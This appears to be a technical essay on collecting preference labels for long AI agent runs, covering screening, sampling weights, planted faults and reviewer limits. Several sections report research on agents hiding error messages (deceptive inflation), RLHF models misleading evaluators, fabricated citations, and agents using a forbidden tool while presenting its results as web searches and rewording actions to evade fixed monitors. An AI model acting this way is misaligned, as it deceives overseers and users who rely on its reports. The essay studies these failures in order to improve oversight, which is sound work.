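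| Leaderboard | Models | Same wrong answer | Expected from random errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | 349 | 42% | 13% |
| Helm | 71 | 60% | 33% |

Kim and colleagues found that more accurate models made more similar mistakes, even when their companies and architectures differed. They also had one model mark another's answers. The marker overrated models less accurate than itself because it accepted wrong answers it would have given too. This effect was strongest for models from its own company or family.

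A developer might choose a screen from another model family to avoid this, but the expected gain is modest. On the Hugging Face data, two models of average accuracy gave the same wrong answer about 54% of the time if they shared a company and an architecture, and 40% if they shared neither. On Helm, the figure was only about two points lower for models from different companies. These results come from exam questions, so they don't measure how much errors would overlap on agent runs.

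Models from different companies can also share an origin. *Preference Leakage* (2025) counts two models as related if they are the same, if one was trained from the other or on its outputs, or if they belong to the same family. Shared preference data can have a similar effect. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) found that four reward models trained on the same dataset often relied on superficial features more than its human labels justified.

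Agreement between the screen and the judge also doesn't show that either is right. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language models with a cheaper and faster kind of judge. The two kinds agreed more than the human labels would explain, and using one to back up the other brought only small gains.

Running a second screen over 234 long runs would cost about $90 at the assumed token price, less than the $150 for reviewing one comparison, so even a modest gain may justify it. A check that doesn't rely on a language model's opinion is more likely to make different mistakes from the first screen. For example, a program that compares the project's files before and after the run will detect a deleted directory however good the agent's report is. To measure how many failures both models still miss, the developer needs a specialist to check a random sample of the runs that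 both passed.

### Counting failures in a selected sample

Reviewers may see many failures and still misjudge how common they are when the outputs they review were selected, just as a selected sample gives the wrong error rate for an AI judge. Selection can also distort estimates of people's preferences. *Learning Preference from Observed Rankings* (2026) points out that people compare visible items more often than obscure ones, so a model trained on those comparisons can confuse exposure with preference.

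Inverse-probability weighting, which corrected the estimate of a judge's bias, also works here. Each reviewed output counts as 1 divided by its chance of selection. Suppose the developer has 1,000 finished runs, and a screen flags 100 as suspicious. The specialist checks 50 flagged runs and 50 others, chosen at random within each group.

| | Runs | Reviewed | Failures found | Weight | Estimated failures |
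|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 100 | 50 | 20 | 2 | 40 |
| Not flagged | 900 | 50 | 1 | 18 | 18 |

The specialist found failures in 21 of 100 reviewed runs, but the weighted estimate is 58 in 1,000, or 5.8%. Its standard error is about 1.8 points, compared with 2.2 for 100 runs chosen completely at random, so concentrating on suspicious runs made the estimate slightly more precise. Nearly all the remaining uncertainty comes from the one failure that the screen did not flag. If the specialist had missed it, the estimate would be 4.0%, and a second such failure would have raised it to 7.6%. The 100 reviews would cost $7,500.

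Pinterest uses this approach to estimate what share of views go to posts that break its rules. Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*, give each post a sampling weight of

(number of views) × (risk score + a small constant)

The constant gives even a post with a very low risk score some chance of selection. The risk score affects only how likely a post is to enter the sample, and a language model then labels the sampled posts. Using the risk score raised the share of violations in the sample by a factor of 6 to 11 and, in a simulation, narrowed the confidence interval by 46%. Raising the score to the fourth power, which concentrates the sample much more heavily on suspicious posts, made the interval 2.9 times as wide as using the plain score. Pinterest labels 10,000 to 100,000 posts a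 day for each policy, so a developer with 100 expert reviews can use the same method but will get less precise estimates.

Li, Zrnic and Candès (2025), in *Robust Sampling for Active Statistical Inference*, show where the extra variance comes from. When weighted human labels correct an AI model's predictions, each example adds

(size of the AI model's error)² × (1/π − 1)

to the sum that determines the variance, where π is its chance of review. If the AI judge wrongly passes a failed run that had a 1 in 4 chance of review, that run adds 3. If the chance was 1 in 36, it adds 35. Selective review therefore backfires when the judge is confident and wrong, and on one set of survey data it did worse than random sampling. Li and colleagues mix the selective rule with uniform sampling, in proportions that depend on how well the judge's uncertainty predicts its errors.

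No weighting can recover outputs that had no chance of review. If the developer always finishes the two highest-scoring of eight runs, the other six have no chance. Farquhar, Gal and Rainforth (2021), in *On Statistical Bias In Active Learning*, prove that the estimate is then off by exactly what the excluded examples would have contributed. They suggest choosing at random some of the time, as the developer does for the audit sample. The sample covers one task in nine, and the developer finishes two of each task's eight runs, chosen at random, so every run has at least a 1 in 36 chance of reaching the specialist.

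The developer also has to record these chances at the time of selection, because reconstructing them later works poorly. *Correctness Conditioning as Selection in Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Evaluation* (2026) studied a test that scored a model's reasoning only when its answer was correct, which made the reasoning look more faithful than it was. Weighting by estimated probabilities removed only 23% or 34% of the gap, depending on the estimation method.

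Weights are safer for measuring than for training. Farquhar and colleagues found that weighting improved simple models such as linear regression but could be useless or harmful for deep neural networks, where the skew from active selection sometimes helps the model generalise. A developer can therefore train on the selected comparisons without weights and use the weights only to estimate failure rates. *Optimal Design for Active Preference Learning with Biased LLM Judges* (2026) shows that when an AI judge labels the selected pairs, the selection rule also changes how much each of the judge's biases affects the learned reward. For example, a rule that picks many pairs differing in length increases the effect of a judge's length bias.

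### Searching for failures on purpose

A small random sample or an audit will probably miss a failure that occurs in 0.5% of runs, so the developer has to search for it. Runs left over from evaluations are a good place to start. Suppose there are 2,000 of these runs and about 10 contain the failure. Using an AI judge to check them all for it costs about $800. If the judge catches eight of the ten and wrongly flags 1% of the runs without the failure, the specialist has 28 runs to check, which costs $2,100. The developer gets eight confirmed failures for $2,900, whereas finding eight by random review would take about 1,600 reviews and cost $120,000. Each failed run can then serve as the rejected output in a training pair.

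The share of outputs flagged is a poor measure of how common the failure is. Here it would be 1.4%, nearly three times the true rate. Dobi and colleagues had the same problem with rare violations, where false alarms matter far more than missed cases. The standard correction depends on knowing the false-alarm rate very precisely. If the developer believed that rate was 0.7% when it was actually 1%, the corrected estimate would be 0.9%, still almost double the true rate.

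A judge can look only for failures that somebody has thought of. To find others, the developer can train a policy to exploit the automatic score and watch what it does. In simulations with hand-written rewards, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues train a policy on a flawed reward, then ask for preferences between its runs and those of an ordinary reference policy. In one environment, an agent that should water tomatoes learns to step onto a sprinkler square that makes every tomato look watered. The flawed reward ranks this run above one that actually waters the tomatoes, and a single comparison is enough to reveal the mistake.

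After two rounds, the method beat all the alternatives in three of four environments and matched the best one in the fourth, a traffic simulation. A rival method that compared the exploiting policy's runs only with each other did worse, even with many more preferences. If all the runs use the same trick, comparing them can't show that the trick is bad. The labels came from the true reward function, so the experiment doesn't show whether people would notice the tricks.

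A developer could approximate this without training a new policy by pairing the runs that the screen scores highest with ordinary runs by the reference model. If the high-scoring runs already exist, each comparison costs $160. The results would show how the screen fails, but not how often.

*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) stresses the difference between finding a failure and estimating its probability, and describes a method that aims to do both for chat. The method alters a model's internal activations so that harmful replies become common, then weights each reply by how likely the original model was to write it. This would be difficult with long runs because the weight is a product of one ratio per token. A difference of 0.1% per token compounds to a factor of about 480 million over 20,000 tokens, so a few runs could dominate the estimate.

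### Whether screening frees reviewers for harder cases

Screening also gives the specialist more comparisons between working programs, which could outweigh these losses. If 20% of runs fail their tests, both runs pass in only about 75 of 117 unscreened comparisons. With screening, the same budget yields 110 comparisons in which both pass, and the specialist spends no time confirming that a broken program is worse than a working one.

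The screen also makes some failures easier to find. Suppose 0.5% of runs pass the tests but contain a security hole. Among the runs that pass, the rate is 0.625%, and the chance that the specialist sees none falls from 31% to 25%. The specialist therefore doesn't see the failures that the screen detects, but sees slightly more of those it misses. Screening is worthwhile if the developer logs the discarded runs and trains against them separately, and if the screen rarely discards good work.

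A developer could test whether screening helps reviewers by giving them screened and unscreened batches for the same number of hours, with a few known failures planted in both before screening. If screening helps, the screened batches should yield more distinct, confirmed failures per hour, counting those that the screen caught. The policy trained on them should also fail less often on new tasks when the screen is not used. Reviewers might instead spend the saved time comparing outputs of nearly equal quality, which teaches the policy little.

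The prediction that screening leaves a policy's failures untouched follows from simple arithmetic and the form of the DPO loss. The evidence on selection and shared errors comes mostly from chat, exam questions and simulations, and none of these studies measured the effect on long agent runs, video or 3D models. A lab could test the prediction by choosing one kind of failure, training one policy with those runs in the comparisons and one without, and then counting how often each policy fails that way. Telling a 5% failure rate from a 2% one takes about 590 runs per policy, which would cost roughly $50,000 per policy if a specialist had to check every run. If software can detect the failure, such as use of a forbidden command, the count would cost about $320 per policy, at $0.55 per run for ordinary coding tasks.

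## Failures that incomplete review misses

A faulty run can pass every screen, reach the specialist and still leave no trace in the labels, because the specialist overlooks the fault. Suppose 0.5% of runs in the invented agent example contain a security hole, and reviewers notice it half the time. The chance that 234 runs yield no recorded case is

(1 − 0.005 × 0.5)²³⁴ ≈ 0.56

compared with 0.31 if reviewers noticed every hole.

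An overlooked fault can do more harm than one that never reaches review, because the reviewer still picks one of the two runs and may pick the faulty one. Suppose the faulty run looks tidier, perhaps because the agent skipped some awkward input checks. It wins 80% of comparisons when the reviewer misses the fault and none when the reviewer notices it. If reviewers notice 30% of these faults, the faulty runs win 0.7 × 0.8 = 56% of their comparisons, and training makes the fault more common. If reviewers notice half, the faulty runs win only 40%, and training makes the fault less common. The two effects balance when reviewers notice 37.5% of the faults.

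### What reviewers go by

Two 131,000-token trajectories contain roughly 200,000 words, which would take about 14 hours to read at an ordinary pace. A $150 review pays for two hours of a specialist's time, so the specialist will read the agent's closing summary, check whether the tests passed and look through the final code change. Someone judging a 3D model may look at only four rendered views, and someone judging a research report may notice that it has many citations without opening them.

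Reviewers who can't check a whole output rely on signs that usually accompany good work, such as a convincing summary. Training on their preferences reinforces whatever made the output look better, and improving the summary may be easier than improving the work. In *DenseDPO*, for instance, a video model learned to generate less motion because reviewers disliked visible faults.

Experiments with chat models show that replies can get better ratings while becoming more misleading. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) compared a model before and after RLHF. After RLHF, more than 80% of its replies got the top rating from evaluators, a 48% increase. In a shopping benchmark, the model also used more of all four kinds of misleading language the study measured: empty rhetoric, weasel words, unverified claims, and true statements chosen to mislead.

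Citations make an answer look reliable, but few people check them. In *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, Naboulsi (2026) put 900 questions to 12 open models at various stages of training. Asking for sources raised the rate of invented citations by 47.8 percentage points more in post-trained models than in base models. Naboulsi also trained a simple preference model on surface features of citations, without information on whether the cited works existed. It preferred the post-trained models' answers 86% of the time because they cited more. Naboulsi considers it possible but unproven that training rewards caused the inventions, since a model that was only following the request for sources could behave the same way.

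Evidence of an agent's fault may lie outside the part that people read. *BAITBENCH* (2026) plants optional shortcuts in machine-learning tasks and has two AI judges look for reward hacking, or scoring well on a measure without doing what it is supposed to measure. In 409 of the 681 cases the judges agreed on, at least one judge considered the exploit directly visible in the agent's submission. In one task, all 41 cases depended on evidence from the trajectory, so a reviewer who opened only the final code would probably have missed them.

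### Hiding an error and avoiding it

*When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote et al., 2024) works out what preference learning converges to when reviewers see only part of what happened. In one example, an agent installs software and can suppress error messages, while the reviewer sees only the log. In a simplified version with invented rewards, a working installation is worth 1, an openly reported failure 0, and a hidden failure −1, because the user will rely on software that isn't there. The reviewer believes that 90% of clean logs come from working installations, so they value a clean log at 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−1) = 0.8.

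| What happened | True reward | What the log shows | Reward the reviewer infers |
|---|---|---|---|
| The installation worked | 1 | No errors | 0.8 |
| It failed and the agent left the error visible | 0 | An error | 0 |
| It failed and the agent hid the error | −1 | No errors | 0.8 |

Under the Bradley–Terry model, a hidden failure beats an open one 69% of the time, just as often as a working installation does. Training on these labels rewards the policy equally for clean logs whether it avoids errors or hides them.

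Suppose the agent can get the installation to work on 60% of tasks. If it reports its failures, its true average reward is 0.6, but the reviewer's estimate is 0.48. If it hides them, the true average drops to 0.2 and the estimate rises to 0.8. Collecting more labels of the same kind would only make training more certain to favour hiding failures.

Lang and colleagues call this deceptive inflation, meaning that the policy looks better to the reviewer and the reviewer overestimates it more than before. If a suspicious reviewer instead believes that only 40% of clean logs are genuine, a clean log is worth −0.2, less than an admitted failure. The agent then does better by printing pages of proof that the installation worked, even if users don't want them. Lang and colleagues call it overjustification when a policy gives up real value to stop the reviewer from underestimating it.

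Suppose that what happened fully determines what the reviewer sees. The paper proves that if the policy that looks best isn't truly best, that policy must show at least one of the two faults relative to a truly best policy that doesn't look best. The argument extends to DPO.

A developer who knew exactly what reviewers believe could partly correct for those beliefs. In simulations, a method with this knowledge found the best policy in three of four cases where the ordinary method failed. In the software example, though, a successful installation looks the same to reviewers whether or not the agent switched off error messages, so the developer can't learn from the labels whether switching them off is acceptable, however accurately they model the reviewer.

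These results describe the policy that perfect optimisation would reach, and actual training may stop at a better one. One reason, discussed in *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026), is that the simplest behaviour that fits most of the feedback may be the intended one. In earlier experiments, strong models trained on labels from weaker models corrected some of the errors in those labels. Such correction is more plausible for scattered mistakes than for a blind spot that every reviewer shares.

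### Evaluators with three or ten minutes

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested this concern with human reviewers in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. They trained one 7-billion-parameter model to answer questions about long stories and another to write short programs. For 250 questions per task, reviewers judged outputs from before and after training without being told which model had produced each one. Thirty-five freelancers had three minutes to judge each answer, while ten students had ten minutes to judge each program and could run it and write their own tests.

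The training reward imitated human approval. For the stories, it came from one of two reward models. For the programs, the reward was 1 if the program passed the two simplest available tests. This rule was based on a pilot study in which evaluators wrote about 2.4 simple tests per program.

| Task and reward | Change in approval | Evaluators' error rate | Wrong outputs that evaluators approved |
|---|---|---|---|
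| Stories, reward model for this task | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Stories, general reward model | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programs | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The outputs barely became more correct. With the first reward model, evaluators did worse than chance. They spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds, compared with 540 for the untrained model's), so they were not trying less hard. Some of the trained model's wrong programs passed all three to five tests that an evaluator wrote, while the untrained model's wrong programs usually failed the first test. The trained model's programs were also harder to read, so evaluators relied more on their tests.

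The story results are now much weaker evidence than they first appeared. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the code and found that training had cut the stories so short that 86–88% of examples lacked the information needed to answer. The reward models never received the stories. A model can't learn to answer correctly without the necessary information, and a reward model without the story can reward only how convincing the argument sounds.

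An ICLR blog post reports that supplying the full stories, along with a newer model and step-by-step reasoning, raised accuracy from 49% to 72% during training. With the newer model and the old truncation, accuracy stayed near chance but did not fall as the reward rose. The rerun covered only one of the three settings and did not repeat the human study. The programming result has problems too, because training cut off roughly a third of the problem descriptions, but nobody has rerun it.

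Both studies are now mainly of historical interest because the models were small and the tasks short. But the flawed set-up is more realistic for expensive outputs than it was for chat, since a reviewer who compares two research reports without opening the sources has about as much information as that reward model had. The rerun is therefore also evidence that access matters, although it changed what both the policy and the judge could read.

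### Agents rewarded only for the answer

In *Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) had three small language models answer questions by searching. The models could also call a forbidden tool that supplied the correct answers. The reward depended only on the final answer, as it would if a reviewer never read the trajectory.

Before training, the models used the forbidden tool on fewer than 1% of questions, and afterwards on at least 99.7%. On 5–15% of questions, depending on the model, the agent also presented the result as coming from an ordinary web search. No people took part in the training, so the experiment shows that rewarding answers alone can produce this behavior, but it doesn't measure how often reviewers would be fooled. The forbidden tool was an unusually tempting shortcut, and a developer could simply have blocked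 it.

### Code review when output doubled

Code review is a workplace example of people having too much to inspect. In June 2025, the technology chief of a mid-sized software company asked its engineers to use AI to double the number of pull requests (proposed code changes) they merged. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) tracks 802 developers there from January 2024 to April 2026.

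| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests per active developer per month | 21.2 | 44.3 |
| Share with any human review | 89% | 68% |
| Share with a written comment from a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |
| Share with an AI review | 19% | 84% |

The number of pull requests rose 3.1-fold while the number of reviewers rose only 1.5-fold, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle. The typical reviewer kept commenting on about three pull requests a month and approved roughly twice as many as before without comment. The company kept up with the volume mostly by sending changes to automated review.

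Code quality did not visibly decline. The share of pull requests that undid an earlier change fell slightly, and developers were no more likely to open a bug fix than a new feature in the weeks after merging AI-written code. These results are reasons not to assume that thinner review let in a lot of bad code. However, He et al. warn that these measures miss undiscovered defects, production incidents and code that is hard to maintain. Reviewers did scrutinize AI-written code, which drew about 9% more human comments and took about 20% longer to review than other changes of similar size by the same author in the same month.

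Reviewers elsewhere describe similar pressure. Newman, Bird and colleagues (2026), in *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices*, interviewed 24 developers at a large software company and surveyed 2,590. Of those who answered the question, 71% said their reviews had shifted towards design and intent, and 14% disagreed. Interviewees described fatigue and shallow or skipped reviews. Developers who used AI to review code did not report less difficulty keeping up, but the busiest developers may have been the most likely to try it, so AI review may still help.

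Open-source projects show a different trend. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (Agarwal, Miller and colleagues, 2026) found that over half of the agent-written pull requests merged in mid-2025 had no human review. By early 2026, the share had fallen to about 14%, the same as for human-written ones. For 40.1% of agent-written changes, though, the only person who examined the change was the developer who had started the agent. The comparable figure for human-written changes was 21.5%. Whether agent-written code gets more or less independent review than human-written code depends on whether that developer counts as an independent reviewer. The paper also cites a study in which individual reviewers became less critical over time, so more review may not mean closer review.

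*Who Pays the Review Cost?* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 239 practitioners, distinguishes whether a change is correct from whether it can be reviewed. An agent can supply a polished description and a set of tests and still leave the reviewer unsure why it made the change or which cases it considered. Respondents wanted a limited scope, a reason grounded in the project, evidence beyond the automatic tests, and a person who would answer questions. A developer could ask agents for some of these before sending their runs to an annotator.

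### From code review to preference labels

The code-review studies show that experienced people look less closely when work arrives faster than they can read it. They don't show how often the resulting judgements are wrong, because nobody knows which merged changes contained faults. A reviewer who approves a change without commenting may also have read it carefully.

Code review and paid annotation also differ as jobs. A code reviewer decides whether one change is good enough, can question its author and may have to maintain the code later. A paid annotator chooses between two outputs and never sees either again, so they have less reason to look closely, but they have time set aside for the task. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) proposes a framework for checking whether changes in an annotator's state during a session distort the labels, but it does not measure an effect.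 Tiredness would be an obvious change to check for, and could affect code reviewers as well.

Incomplete review affects training directly when a developer uses merged code as training data. OpenHands, for example, trained its critic on which lines of agent-written code survived. At the company that He and colleagues studied, about half of all pull requests had an approval without comment. A model trained on merges would learn from these pull requests as if somebody had endorsed every line.

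### Planting faults to measure detection

A developer can measure how much reviewers miss by planting faults in runs. The developer takes a good run, adds a known fault, such as a removed permission check, and edits the agent's summary to match. A reviewer then receives the edited run mixed in with ordinary runs. It should be paired with a different run of the same task, because the fault would be easy to spot if it were the only difference between the two.

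If reviewers notice 10 of 20 planted faults, the 95% confidence interval for their detection rate is about 30–70%. Using 20 of the 117 comparisons for planted faults costs about $3,400 of the budget. The lower the detection rate, the weaker the evidence from a clean record. If reviewers detect every failure, 234 runs with no reported failures put the failure rate below 1.3%. That bound rises to 2.5% if they detect half of failures, and to 4.2% if they detect 30%.

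*EduPanel* (2026) used planted errors to test experts checking an AI's ratings of teaching videos. The experts caught 44% of the errors and wrongly flagged 10% of the correct ratings. Catching an error often did not change the experts' own ratings, which they revised in 21% of cases with a planted error and 17% of cases without one. For preference data, a developer should therefore count how often a planted fault changes the label, as well as how often the reviewer mentions it.

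The share of planted faults that reviewers catch only roughly indicates how many of the policy's own faults they would catch. Training favours faults that reviewers overlook, so the policy's own faults may become harder to spot while the planted ones stay the same. In Wen and colleagues' programming test, evaluators rejected about 70% of wrong programs before training and 52% after. Developers who find real faults in the current policy's runs should add them to the test.

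### AI help that points to evidence

An AI assistant can read the whole trajectory and tell the reviewer where to look. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) found in *Human-AI Complementarity* that how the assistant presents its findings matters. They had people check the factual accuracy of 1,918 sentences written by Gemini. An AI model that searched the web served as either a second rater or an assistant.

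| Who judged the sentences | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| One person, on average | 75.1% |
| Majority vote of several people | 80.6% |
| AI alone | 87.7% |
| AI, with people judging the 280 sentences it was unsure about | 89.3% |
| The same, with people seeing the AI's evidence | 91.3% |

The assistant worked best when it showed only search results and quotations. When it also showed its verdict and confidence, raters relied on it too much, including when it was wrong. As raters gained practice, however, even showing only the evidence stopped helping, and the more leading kinds of assistance made them less accurate. Checking a sentence is also much easier than checking an agent run. Jain and colleagues mention that CriticGPT, an earlier AI critic for code, outperformed individual people, and that people working with it did no better than it did alone.

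Li and colleagues require their critic to name a suspicious action, quote the part of the trajectory that shows it and explain the connection. Software checks that the quotation occurs in the trajectory, and a separate model decides whether it supports the accusation. If the accusation passes both checks, the agent loses reward. The table shows how often agents used the forbidden tool after each kind of training. The runs with oversight started from agents that already used the tool almost every time.

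| Training | Gemma-3-4B | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward for the answer only | 99.7% | 99.9% | 100.0% |
| With a fixed monitor | 100.0% | 99.7% | 37.0% |
| With an evidence-citing critic that stays fixed | 48.0% | 97.3% | 24.8% |
| With an evidence-citing critic that keeps training | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

Fixed monitors caught simple cases at first, but the agents tried different wordings until one escaped detection, and training then reinforced that wording. Without the check on quotations, the separate model accepted about half of the false accusations, and the agent kept using the tool. Having agents criticise their own reasoning also stopped the forbidden calls, but those agents answered far fewer questions correctly.

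A human reviewer could use this kind of critic as a guide to a long run. The critic would list the steps worth opening without giving a verdict. It might still miss the faults that other models miss, so the reviewer should also look at some steps it did not flag.

### More readers, or more runs

At the specialist's rate, reading both trajectories in full would cost $1,050 for each comparison, and the budget would cover only 18 comparisons. Even with perfect detection, there would be an 83% chance of missing a failure that occurs in 0.5% of runs. Quicker reviews catch only half of the faults, but they cover many more runs, which lowers the chance of missing that failure to 56%.

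A second reader has a similar drawback. If two specialists each notice half of the faults independently, together they notice 75%, but the budget then covers only 62 comparisons, and the chance of recording no failure rises to 63%. A second run is therefore more useful than a second reading for finding rare faults. The second reading is better for labeling a particular pair correctly, though it helps less than it would if raters' errors were independent. Five independent raters who were each right 75.1% of the time would reach about 90% by majority vote, whereas Jain and colleagues' raters, with about five and a half ratings per sentence, reached 80.6%, because people tend to misjudge the same sentences.

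The developer can also split one review between two specialists without paying for more hours. One reads the code change and the tests, and the other reads the commands the agent ran. Both may miss a fault that is visible only when the commands are read alongside the code and tests, so someone has to compare the specialists' notes before choosing the preferred output.

If reviewers always read just the summary and the final code, training can push faults into the steps that nobody reads. Reviewers could also open some steps at random. Someone who opens 6 of 40 steps has a 15% chance of seeing a fault confined to one step. If every run has such a fault, the chance of seeing at least one in ten runs is about 80%.

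### Running the output

Running a program or opening a mesh in the software that will use it shows faults that a summary or a rendered view can hide. Wen and colleagues' evaluators could run the programs but were still misled, because they mostly tried simple inputs and training had rewarded programs for passing simple tests. Much better checks existed, since the problems came with 34 tests on average. A developer can keep a varied set of tests out of training and run them before the reviewer starts. For 3D work, the developer could similarly choose the camera angles after the model has finished the mesh.

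### Recording what the reviewer inspected

A label reflects only what the reviewer looked at. Review software can log which files, steps or views the reviewer opened, but training usually ignores this and applies the label to the whole output. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025) suggests that if reviewers see only part of a run, and the model understands that part no better than they do, the developer should show the reward model only the same part. Otherwise, the reward model may attribute the reviewer's choice to something the reviewer never saw.

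This avoids one mistake but not the one in the installation example, where a reward model given only the log still scores a hidden failure the same as a working installation. The record is more useful for finding gaps in the review. If it shows that reviewers opened the command history in only 20 of 117 comparisons, the other 97 labels are weak evidence about the actions recorded there, and the developer can have some of them reviewed again.

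### Letting reviewers say they cannot tell

A reviewer who has to choose without being able to check will choose by appearance. Suppose the specialist can verify the answer in 60% of the 117 comparisons and guesses in the rest, getting half of the guesses right. Then 20% of the labels are wrong, and the 117 labels contain as much information about evenly matched pairs as 42 correct ones, by the formula (1 − 2e)² with an error rate e of 0.2. If the specialist could answer "cannot tell", the developer would have 70 correct labels, and training on those would be better than training on all 117. The advantage is larger if the guesses consistently favour polish.

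The two studies of human evaluators discouraged them from saying they were unsure. Jain and colleagues offered the option "Can't confidently assess" but asked raters to avoid it and scored it as wrong. Wen and colleagues set bonuses to discourage people evaluating programs from reporting 50% confidence. Those rules make sense in a test of accuracy, but in preference labeling they would push unsure evaluators to guess, and the guesses would become training data. Neither study tested whether letting evaluators abstain leads to a better policy.

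The undecided pairs will mostly come from tasks that are hard to check, so if the developer drops every "cannot tell", the policy will learn nothing about those tasks. The developer can instead send a random share of these pairs to a longer review. If annotators are paid by the comparison, they have to earn as much for an honest "cannot tell" as for a choice, and the developer can include a few pairs with known answers to check whether anyone is using it to avoid work.
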